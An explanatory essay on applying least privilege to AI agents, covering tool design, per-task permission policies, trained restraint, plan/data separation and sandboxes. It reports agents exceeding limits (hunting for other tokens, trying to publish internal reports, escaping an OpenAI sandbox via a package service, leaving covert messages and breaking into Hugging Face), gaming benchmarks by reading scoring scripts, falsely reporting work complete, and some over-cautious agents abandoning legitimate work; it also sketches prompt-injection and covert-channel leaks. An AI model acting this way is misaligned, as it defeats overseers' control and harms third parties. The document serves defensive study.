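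Access to the open web also lets information out. To load a page, the agent sends a request to a server, and the address in that request can contain confidential text. Pages can also contain planted instructions, and a research agent reads many pages written by strangers. Leaks can happen without an attacker. In a third case from Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The permission check blocked that too.

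Most research also involves running code, including other people's, and some of it takes a lot of computing power. AI research also needs access to models and the clusters that train them. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, has research agents that work overnight to improve scores on evaluation metrics and leave finished code changes for people to review in the morning. Such an agent has to change an experiment's code and start new runs, often on shared machines. The same access may let it use up other researchers' computing time, copy a model, or edit the script that calculates its own score.

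Agents have already taken similar shortcuts. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shell and a set of simulated office tasks. During development, some agents took the answers from scoring scripts in the benchmark's public repository instead of doing the work. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The researchers then blocked the repository and encrypted the files for all the runs they reported. They could do this because they knew where the answers were, which is seldom the case with an open question.

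### How much general tools improve performance

General tools are harder to withhold because agents do worse without them. Early evidence came from CodeAct, a 2024 study in which agents wrote their actions as code instead of filling in a structured form for each tool call. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised success on tasks with several tools by up to 20% and took 30% fewer turns.

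Two larger studies from 2026 compare general tools with catalogs of narrow ones. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 729 tasks across the business platforms ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. One agent had a ready-made catalog of narrow tools (83 for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext). Another had only a terminal and files, and called each platform's programming interface (API) directly.

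Mak and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, compared agents that had only narrow tools with agents that had only the Bash shell. They tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates work at a software company, and the researchers wrote 60 narrow tools for it. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and has 20 such tools.

| Comparison | Narrow tools | Terminal or shell |
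|---|---|---|
| Bechard and colleagues, all 729 tasks (success rate) | 32.9–39.2% | 72.7–78.7% |
| Bechard and colleagues, 444 tasks of types the catalogs covered (success rate) | 51.6–60.0% | 72.7–78.8% |
| Mak and colleagues, TheAgentCompany, 174 tasks (score) | 44.9–45.3% | 67.1–69.4% |
| Mak and colleagues, APEX-Agents, 480 tasks (score) | 39.8–41.1% | 44.6–48.5% |

Gaps in the catalogs explain much of the difference in the first row. The ServiceNow catalog lacked the tools for 210 of that platform's 330 tasks, including every task that involved ordering an item. The tools that did exist often let the agent fill in only some of the fields a task required. Bechard and colleagues used existing catalogs without improving them, so their figures show how much performance drops with off-the-shelf tools, and better tools could narrow the gap.

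Both teams also tested designs between the two extremes, which help show where the advantage comes from. Bechard and colleagues gave one agent a single tool that could send any request to a platform's API, but no shell or files. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it completed 73.5% of the tasks, compared with 72.7% for the terminal, and with Opus 4.6 it completed 79.2%, compared with 78.7%. Mak and colleagues let agents write programs that could only call the narrow tools. Averaged over both models, these programs scored 3.5 points above ordinary tool calls on TheAgentCompany and 1.5 points below them on APEX-Agents, though the second difference may be due to chance. The shell scored 21.2 and 7.7 points higher than these restricted programs on the two benchmarks, respectively.

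Writing code therefore does not seem to help much by itself. Most of the gain appears to come from operations that the catalog leaves out, which is a problem for least privilege because those operations give the agent more authority. The result for the single API tool is more encouraging, since a tool tied to one platform cannot read the files on a developer's laptop, and it worked as well as a terminal for these tasks. But most of the tasks took only a handful of requests to one system, and Bechard and colleagues expect a terminal to do better when an agent must handle large amounts of data or change many records at once.

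The format in which a model is given its operations also affects how well it performs. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave agents the same operations either as structured tools or as typed commands. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with tools and 56.7 with commands in a simulated household, but 64.4 with tools and 59.5 with commands in a simulated shop. Patel and colleagues compared structured calls with code on 309 test questions, using functions that only recorded the calls. Code did at least as well for 11 of 14 models, but three OpenAI models lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote line breaks incorrectly. Some of the gap between a shell and a catalog of tools may therefore come from format, and that part may change with the next model.

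In some studies, though, agents did better with specific tools than with general-purpose ones. In *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025), agents repaired the fewest failed builds of Android apps with a shell, more with a tool for Gradle (the program that builds the apps), and the most with a tool that only ran the build. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that agents scored an average of 13.8 points higher with specific tools than with a text-based web browser when they were given exactly the right tools, and 5.4 points higher when they had to search for them.

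Neither result shows that an agent can do the work with less authority. An agent that can edit the project can run almost anything through a tool called "run_build", just as it can through the test command. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues' agents kept a shell and a Python interpreter, and their 18,000 tools exposed nearly everything the services could do. Specific tools can help a model concentrate on the task, which is a good reason to build them even where they don't reduce its authority.

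Even a narrow catalog of tools may contain a general one that nobody noticed. On 12 of the ServiceNow tasks, the agent with narrow tools created a "script include", a piece of code that runs on ServiceNow's own servers with the account's privileges, and used it to reach data that no tool exposed. Bechard and colleagues conclude that the narrow catalog did not prevent the action and only made it harder to audit. They think it is better to limit the credential than the list of commands. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it against attacks.

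The terminal did lead to slightly more attempts at unrequested changes. When asked only for information, agents with a terminal tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs, compared with 2 of 466 for agents with narrow tools. In the clearest case, the task was to read an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token instead. These numbers are small, and the tasks offered few chances to do lasting damage.

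### Work that only looks general

An agent that answers customers' questions may only need to look up orders, issue refunds up to a fixed amount, and pass conversations to a person, even though customers can write about anything. It can still refund the wrong customer, but the company can cap the loss in advance. The agent that summarizes GitHub issues may also need only a few actions, whatever the issues are about.

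Narrow tools also reduce performance less in some kinds of work than in others. In Mak and colleagues' tests, all the designs scored about the same on corporate law, where the agents worked with contracts and other documents. The gap between designs was widest in software engineering.

A restricted system can do better than a general one when the steps are known beforehand. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) compares a specialist system that follows a human-written workflow with two general coding agents, Cline and Roo. The specialist made 1.27 tool-call errors per run, while the general agents made 3.19 and 3.22. The general agents often answered as soon as they had enough information and skipped the remaining prescribed steps. Skipping steps is a fault in a fixed procedure, but in debugging it may be sensible to abandon a plan once the cause is clear.

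The wording of a request can decide which kind of work it is. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a bug report and suggests a patch. The agent only has to read, and Tu and Tu count any write as excessive. If the user asks for proof that the patch works, the agent has to run code. The same can happen in customer support. When a customer writes that she has paid twice, a narrow tool can find the duplicate charge and refund it, but finding out why it happened may require investigating the nightly payment job.

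## Narrowing permissions task by task

No single set of permissions fits all of an agent's tasks, so several research groups have tried adjusting permissions for each task. Their methods protect best when each tool does one well-defined thing, and they lose most of their effectiveness when a task includes running code.

### Policies derived from the request

In the GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, software could write the short policy for commenting on issue 745 as soon as the user asks for the comment. The user then adds a second request, "summarize issue 745 for me".

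The second request only requires the agent to read, but the agent has already opened the issue, so the model's context (the text it works from) includes whatever people wrote there. If a model derives the new policy from that context, a planted sentence can influence which permissions it grants. The safe alternative is to clear the context and derive the policy from the new request alone, but then the agent loses what it has learned, which matters far more after three hours of debugging than after one comment.

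A request can also grow while the agent carries it out. Issue 745 may depend on another issue, and a helpful agent would then summarize both. The agent would open the second issue only because of a sentence in the first, but a prompt injection also works through text the agent reads. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish legitimate additions from injections by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, though they add that its origin is hard to establish in current agents.

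Some policies are narrower than a list of allowed tools. OAuth, a common standard for giving software access to users' accounts, grants permission for a general operation such as "transfer". *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes that submitting a task should authorize only the specific operations it implies, such as a transfer of 100 dollars to Bob. This suits requests that specify the operation better than those that don't, such as a request to fix a bug.

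### Automatic narrowing and approved widening

Christodorescu and colleagues think policies should be written in a language that software can analyze, so that it can tell when a new policy gives the agent more access than the old one. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this, *Progent*. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as results come in.

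Progent checks each proposed policy with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If the current policy already allows every tool call that the proposed one allows, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
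2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the account and post to Slack. The solver classes this as a widening, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that one recipient. This is a narrowing and takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model falls for it and proposes adding the tool that sends email, the solver detects another widening, which the approver can refuse.

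Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent.

However, they obtained the 1.0% with a setting that approved every widening automatically. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to that result, which came from the model writing sensible policies. Even the first policy, left unchanged, cut successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were widenings, so the reviewer had few to check. This matters because people who receive many requests tend to approve them too readily.

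The 6% would probably be much higher in an investigation like the one into the failed payment job, where each finding led to a system nobody had thought to list. A more basic limit is that Progent restricts the set of calls, A(P), not the set of effects, E(T). A policy for repairing a build might allow only editing the project's files and running its tests. The solver can prove that this policy never widens, but the policy gives the agent as much authority as a shell from the start. Shi, He and colleagues state that Progent does not stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires.

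### Predicting what a task needs

A model that writes policies has to predict which permissions the task will use. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, which tests this on 120 realistic terminal tasks. Given the instruction and the environment, the model writes a policy for which files the agent may read, write and execute. Programs then check whether the task can be completed under that policy and whether attacks succeed. According to Tu and Tu, the results show that frontier models can withhold access the task needs while granting access it does not need. Telling a model to be stricter or more generous overall would reduce one of these errors and probably increase the other.

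*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on company tasks, found a similar split between models. Some explored widely and ran into access restrictions on their first step, while others were so cautious that they abandoned legitimate work. Telling the agents which checks they had to make largely fixed the failures, and *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) suggests that stating limits explicitly also helps automated checkers. Both approaches require a person to know the relevant checks or limits beforehand.

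Some tasks have no single smallest grant to predict. Suppose a task needs to read a user's mail, and a service offers one permission that covers mail and calendars and another that covers mail and contacts. Either is enough, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables and found no unique smallest grant for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's interface. Ranking permissions by power could break the tie, but Microsoft's ranking puts a grant that reaches 355 Graph operations on the same level as one that reaches 11.

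For tasks that recur, the owner can measure which permissions are needed instead of predicting them. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a coding task once with all the permissions that a project's instruction file requests, then again with one permission removed. If both versions of the code pass the same tests, the task did not need that permission. *Aletheia* uses this comparison to find malicious instruction files, such as one that tells the agent to upload an archive before renaming a function. It caught all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average.

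Removing a permission is hard because permissions overlap and depend on one another. Taking away access to one file has no effect if the agent can still read the whole folder, and an agent that runs a script also needs permission to run its interpreter. The method also requires tests that define success before the work begins. That is reasonable for renaming a function, but nobody can write a complete test for a bug whose cause is unknown.

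### Leases and budgets

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent spends from a budget to borrow authority. The idea of spending to gain access goes back to a 2004 report for the US intelligence community, which proposed that staff spend risk tokens to see documents. Under elastic least privilege, the agent always holds a small baseline of authority. The owner sets an envelope, which is the most the agent may borrow without a change of policy. A ceiling forbids dangerous combinations, no matter how much the agent would spend. The agent leases everything above the baseline and loses it when the lease expires or the budget runs out.

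The price depends on two things. The first is the power of each permission, with example weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. The second is how close the session has come to the ceiling. The main rule in their example forbids three properties from occurring together: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. A session with k of the three has a proximity of φ = k/3, and the price is multiplied by

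s = 1/(1 − φ).

The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, and the system refuses the request. A property stays with the session after the lease ends, because the agent may still have what it read in its context. The cost per minute is then

ρ = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

where w is the weight of each borrowed permission and h is a surcharge that starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made other requests recently.

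Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which strangers can write, so it starts with one of the three properties. Writing to a public repository adds a second. Leaving out the surcharge, the prices are:

| Authority borrowed | Multiplier | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | 1.5 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Read and write the code | 3 | (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 |
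| Read, write and administer the repository | 3 | (1 + 3 + 9) × 3 = 39 |

Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling rules out the last row. An agent that borrows read and write access at the start and keeps both for 20 minutes uses 240 units. A more careful agent reads for 6 minutes, which uses 9 units, then adds write access for another 6 minutes and returns both. The surcharge raises its rate from 12 to about 14 units a minute for the second part, for a total of 93 units. Most of the saving comes from returning the permissions early, since holding both for the same 12 minutes would have used 144 units.

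Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which an instruction planted in a public issue tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for another. When it tries to publish the code through a pull request (a proposed change to a public repository), the ceiling blocks the attempt because the session would then have all three properties. The budget only limits how many repositories the agent can read before then. They accept that a budget limits exposure and not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds.

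Elastic least privilege is a proposal that has not been evaluated. The figures come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the behavior visible, and nobody has yet tested whether an agent would respond to the prices. The proposal's guarantees also hold only if every action the agent can take goes through the component that issues its credentials. That condition fails if the agent can use a shell to find another key on the same machine.

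The example weights have no entry for running code either. On a laptop with private files and an open internet connection, a shell gives access to sensitive data and a way to send it out. An agent that has read a public issue would then have all three properties, so with an accurate label, the ceiling would forbid the repair. An owner could leave one property off the label to allow the repair, but the ceiling would then allow the combination it is meant to prevent.

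### The agent's own choice of tools

Even a well-chosen set of permissions leaves the agent some choice of tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, the test in which 6 of 11 agents chose more powerful tools than they needed in over 30% of cases. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six simulated tools, three narrow and three powerful, any of which could complete the task. The narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a dropped connection. The agent has five turns, and a scenario counts against it if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three narrow ones.

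The share of such scenarios was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool in 53 scenarios, but started with one in only 5, and in 35 it had already tried two narrow tools. An engineer whose first two tools had failed might do the same, so the rates overstate how reckless the stronger models are. But the same behavior is dangerous outside a simulation, as when the agent at Anthropic hit an authentication error and searched for other tokens.

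Telling the agents to prefer narrow tools, and to retry before escalating, made them use powerful tools less often, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail. Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues applied a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, one model's use of powerful tools fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, while another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at reducing the use of powerful tools worked better. After seeing examples of restraint and then receiving rewards for it, Qwen3-8B used powerful tools in 27.0% of scenarios and kept nearly all of its general ability.

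Tu and Tu extended this kind of training to a terminal, where the command the agent types matters rather than the tool it picks. They rate every action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running programs, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. Each task has a sufficient level on each dimension, and training penalizes only the excess. After training on 1,500 tasks, a small model completed 98.5% of test runs without exceeding its authority, up from 64.4%.

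Most of that improvement came from finishing more tasks. The number of runs that succeeded safely rose by 988, while the number in which the agent finished the task but exceeded its authority fell by only 109, from 4.6% to 0.8% of the total. Tu and Tu also picked the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the other two scored about 86%, compared with 97.6% for the chosen run. The training carried over poorly to unfamiliar tools. On ToolPrivBench, the model chose excessive power in 45.0% of scenarios, almost exactly as often as before training. Another 400 training tasks, half of them modeled on that benchmark, lowered this to 38.1%, and to 26.7% with an instruction in the prompt to show restraint.

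Training is the only method in this group that affects what an agent does inside a shell, and it should help most with overeagerness. But it only makes misuse less likely. Tu and Tu conclude that trained restraint does not replace permission checks and sandboxes.

The host can also hide powerful tools from the agent until the task needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes revealing a risky tool only when it lies on a shortest path to the goal and a trusted source has confirmed the authorization. An agent summarizing an email, for example, never sees the tool for sending one. In the paper's tests, this stopped planted text from triggering calls to hidden tools, except when the text could forge the confirmation. The method also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after authorization, and it does little to limit a coding agent, which needs its shell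 almost from the start.

### Limiting the model itself

Least privilege could also apply to what the model is able to compute. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, start from the worry that every user of a language model has access to everything it knows, including dangerous biology. A model's knowledge is stored in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Rauba and colleagues approximate each chosen matrix as a sum of simple parts and use only the first g of them:

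W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g,

where each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. A higher g includes everything available at a lower one, so g works as a dial. One component examines the request, another sets the dial, and a third applies the setting while the model runs. Rauba and colleagues fine-tune the model to work at both full and reduced settings, and report that they can suppress chosen abilities with limited damage to others.

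This may be useful for keeping dangerous knowledge from a chatbot's users, but it does little to make an agent with a shell safer. A command that deletes a database is short and takes little skill to write. Debugging and sabotage also require much of the same knowledge, so a setting low enough to prevent sabotage would probably prevent debugging too.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

Prompt injection works because the same model reads untrusted text and decides what to do next. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) divides these two jobs between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a plan to tell Bob about a meeting when his email address is somewhere in a chat channel.

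1. A privileged model, which receives the user's request but none of the messages, writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. At the extraction step, the interpreter gives the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an email address.
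4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy before sending anything.

An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step, because the plan already exists, but can post a false address for Bob. A policy against sending to addresses from untrusted sources would block the false address, but it would also block Bob's real address, which comes from the same channel. The user would then have to supply the address some other way.

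A plan in this form can also be checked before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert it into a diagram of possible steps, which a program tests against rules such as requiring the incident team's approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the restricted Python leaves out features such as arbitrary loops and the check may reject some safe plans.

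Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model keep choosing steps as results arrive. It labels all data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and combined data takes the stricter labels. A policy can therefore forbid risky actions, such as sending mail to outsiders, once an untrusted email enters the planner's context. To avoid blocking the planner too often, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass to tools without reading them. If the planner needs a detail from a variable, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format.

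With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. With the policies off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic planner because of its extra machinery, and the policies block some further tasks. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Hiding untrusted data is therefore worthwhile for anyone who has already decided to enforce such policies.

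The drawbacks of narrowing permissions depend heavily on the kind of task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and final answer would solve it whatever the data. Doing everything due today in a to-do app is data-dependent, because the planner has to know what is on the list. Debugging is an extreme case, since almost every step depends on the result of the one before. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this dependence as a fundamental limitation of two-model designs when untrusted data specify the steps themselves.

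A plan can include branches for different findings, but an attacker may then be able to choose which branch the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering, where a manipulated webpage or image triggers a step that the plan allows only under other conditions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels that track data, but not the decisions based on it, do not protect every plan. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels those decisions.

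Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES both assume tools with well-defined meanings. A policy for sending a message can check the recipient, but a shell's argument is a program, and its label records only where the text came from. A bug fix depends on logs, test output and code that other people wrote, so under strict labels nearly every fix would be untrusted and the agent could never test it. The owner can mark the repository and its logs as trusted, but then the labels do not protect against instructions planted there.

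### When the permission is "run code here"

For the failing build, a good policy can remove the agent's access to email, payments and every other repository. This is worth doing because each would have been an easy route for an attacker. But the agent still needs permission to run code it has edited.

The owner can still decide when the agent holds this permission. In the payment investigation, the first four steps only involved reading, so the agent didn't need to run code until it had a possible cause to test. Granting the permission only then shortens the time in which a mistake can do damage. It helps less against prompt injection, because by then the agent has read the logs and anything an attacker planted in them. After the permission expires, a program the agent started may still be running and a key it copied may still work, so the owner may have to stop the program and replace the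 key.

The owner can also decide where the code runs. If it runs on a separate machine that has a copy of the project but no passwords or network connection, the same permission gives the agent access only to the copy.

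## Confining the agent to a limited environment

A machine that holds only a copy of the project is one kind of sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. The agent keeps the same tools T, including its shell, and can run whatever it writes, but the tools' effects E(T) shrink because there is less on the machine for them to act on. The owner only has to decide what programs in the sandbox may access, without predicting what each one will do.

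### Files and processes

File access is usually the first thing to limit. Before a command starts, the agent's host has the operating system restrict the command to certain folders, such as the project folder and one for temporary files. The restriction also covers any program the command starts, so it applies to a Python script even when a rule on the agent's built-in file tools would not.

The agent can still read and damage anything inside the permitted folders, including keys that developers have left there. Its edits can also have effects outside the sandbox. If the agent edits a test and a developer later runs it in an ordinary terminal, the test runs with all of the developer's access.

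Process isolation separates the agent's programs from everything else on the machine. A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware, so a program usually has to exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to escape. That software typically exposes less to attack than a whole kernel. Either a container or a virtual machine can prevent an agent from killing other people's programs.

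Gold (2026), in *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, describes how containers give each of his agents its own copy of the code, let it run test servers without disturbing the others, and limit the damage if it deletes something in the wrong folder. He doesn't rely on containers to stop a hijacked agent, because he also gives his agents passwords and access to production machines.

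### Outgoing connections and the confinement problem

An agent in a sandbox with no network connection cannot send anything to an outside server. If the agent needs some access, the owner can route its connections through a proxy that allows only approved destinations. Data can still leak to an approved destination. For example, if GitHub is on the list because the project is stored there, the agent can also reach strangers' repositories at the same address.

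Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program can't pass the data to its author. Blocking files and messages is not enough if the program is allowed to send its author a bill, because the bill can encode some of the data. Lampson called this a legitimate channel. He also described covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can make the computer busy at some moments and idle at others, and a second program that measures the load can read the pattern as ones and zeros.

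An agent can leak information through choices that look harmless. If it may download any one of 1,024 software packages, each request can convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to anyone who can see which package it chose, so 26 requests can transmit a 256-bit key. A stricter proxy could slow the leak by offering fewer packages or limiting the number of requests.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. If it can call others, each of them must be trustworthy or confined as well. An agent's owner therefore has to examine both the sandbox and every service it can reach, such as the one that supplies packages.

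### Credentials held outside the sandbox

An agent often needs a service that requires a password or key. Instead of putting the key in the sandbox, the owner can give it to a broker, a separate program that uses the key on the agent's behalf:

1. The agent sends the broker a request that contains no key.
2. The broker checks whether its rules allow the request.
3. If they do, the broker adds the key and sends the request to the service.
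4. The broker returns the service's answer to the agent.

The agent can't copy the key or keep it after the job. The owner can also cut off access in one place and see which requests the agent made. An agent that searches its environment for other tokens, as one did at Anthropic, will find none if the broker holds every credential.

A developer can easily leave a key where an agent can read it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested coding agents in a container and accidentally left the keys for four AI companies' services in every agent's environment. One agent listed its environment and printed all four keys. No agent used another company's key, but any of them could have read it.

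Gold's arrangement protects secrets less well than a broker does. His agents' commands fetch secrets from a vault by name, which normally keeps the values out of the model's context, but the agents can read the values if they need to. He points out that hiding a key doesn't remove the biggest risk. An agent with a root shell on a production server has full control of the machine and can delete the whole system without ever seeing the key.

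A broker limits harm better when it handles narrow requests, such as payments to approved recipients. When it only opens a shell on a production server, judging commands is as hard for it as for any other gate.

### The payment job in a sandbox

Applied to the failing payment job, these layers work well for some steps and poorly for others.

| Part of the job | Limit the owner can keep | Opening the job forces |
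|---|---|---|
| Read the code and logs | Copies of both, with no network | Customer details may come in with the logs |
| Find what the job was waiting for | A broker with a read-only database account | A connection to the live database |
| Reproduce the failure | A virtual machine with copied data and no network | The finance team's report program must be there too |
| Release the repair | Little, once the code runs in production | The agent's code gets the job's access |
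| Charge the missed customers | A broker that accepts only listed customers and amounts | Real payments |

The agent can try to reproduce the failure in a sandbox, because it needs to run edited code but does not need to affect anything real. But a sandbox built like the test environment would lack the finance report and so hide the cause. The engineer can add the report only after the agent has found it by looking at live systems.

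The release is harder to confine because the repair has to run in production with the payment key. A sandbox can limit what the agent does while it prepares the code, but a person or an automated check must review the code before it leaves the sandbox.

### Configuration and lost work

Even ordinary programs need access that a strict sandbox denies. In an example from *Help! My coding agent can run code*, R fails with an obscure error if it can't write to the temporary folder. It also can't use installed packages without read access to the package folder, or install new ones without write access. The agent may also need to read a GitHub issue, consult documentation on a website or fetch data from a database. The owner can permit each site separately, but this quickly becomes annoying, according to the post.

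A sandbox can save people time, though, because commands that stay inside it need no approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. That is a large reduction even allowing for the company's interest in promoting its product, but the figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented or how many tasks it made harder.

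Dhuri's tests provide some indirect evidence on how confinement affects task success. The container could reach only the AI company's service and a local imitation of a web service, and the agents had no web access. In runs without extra instructions, their code still passed 98.2% of the hidden tests. However, the agents worked on small programs that needed nothing from outside, with main files of 57 to 123 lines, and Dhuri did not repeat the tasks without the network limits. The result suggests that confinement reduces task success little when the work is self-contained. It would probably reduce it much more in the payment job.

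Gold gives his agents production access so that they can investigate an outage, release a fix and check that it worked. Without that access, he has to do those steps himself, which he says slows things down significantly. He accepts the risk because he thinks the newest models are hard to trick, though he still wouldn't open an unfamiliar GitHub project with an agent that has so much access.

### Written rules and enforced boundaries

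Some teams instead write a rules file, a page of instructions that tells coding agents what they may and may not do. This is much easier than configuring a sandbox. Dhuri tested whether such a file works as a control by comparing a 278-word rules file with an enforced gate.

The study covered Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which ran a DeepSeek model. Dhuri turned off their permission prompts. Three of the agents faced four kinds of temptation:

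- A service refused a request, and the documentation mentioned an older route marked as forbidden.
- A credential had expired, but a more powerful token and a destructive shortcut were available.
- Material that the agent had to read contained a planted instruction.
- A file recommended installing an invented package that the task didn't need.

For the first three, Dhuri could place a gate in front of the imitation service. The gate was a simple filter with no AI model that blocked and recorded forbidden requests.

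The agents tried to cross the boundary in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 of their requests. In another 45 runs, with no gate and a neutral file of the same length, forbidden requests reached the service in 7. The service itself refused the requests in 3 of those.

These figures show that the gate worked, but not how well the rules file would work alone. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, every run at these boundaries had the gate, with or without the rules file. There was one hint that the file changed behavior. In all 5 runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found, while in the 5 runs with the file, no such token reached the service. But in one of the runs with the file, the agent tried to send an administrator's token to the destructive route, and only the gate stopped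 it.

The rules file also unexpectedly lowered Codex CLI's score. It passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required agents to add idempotency keys, which prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice, and another required them to do exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI added the keys even though the task didn't specify them. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

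A rules file can still tell an agent what its user wants, which may prevent honest mistakes, but its effect depends on how the model interprets it. The gate blocked the requests regardless of why the agent made them. This worked because Dhuri knew which routes to forbid and every request had to pass through the gate. Those conditions are harder to meet for a shell on a real company's network.

### OpenAI's sandboxes in 2026

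OpenAI's research sandboxes faced a much harder test than Dhuri's gate. In July 2026, the company was running ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software, and had reduced the models' usual safeguards to find the limit of their abilities. According to OpenAI (2026), the environment was highly isolated, and the models could use the network only to install packages through an internal service. They got past this boundary, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to ExploitGym.

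According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problem had started during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in the package service. Two weeks later, one agent used the service to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a failure of the service in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI had rebuilt the service by July 8, but agents regained internet access and set up a new message board that same day. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, nearly ten weeks after the first message.

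The package service was a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. The agents needed it for their work, and they used it for messages OpenAI never intended it to carry. The service also had the internet access that the sandboxes lacked, so the limits on the sandboxes were only as effective as the limits on the service.

In OpenAI's account, no outside attacker was involved; the models were trying to complete their assigned test by cheating, and they rarely gave up. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Few coding agents work under such conditions, so the incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary one would break out, but it is much better evidence that a capable model can turn one necessary opening into general access.

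### The cost of closing the gaps

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly. The company then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume, and some needed further changes first.

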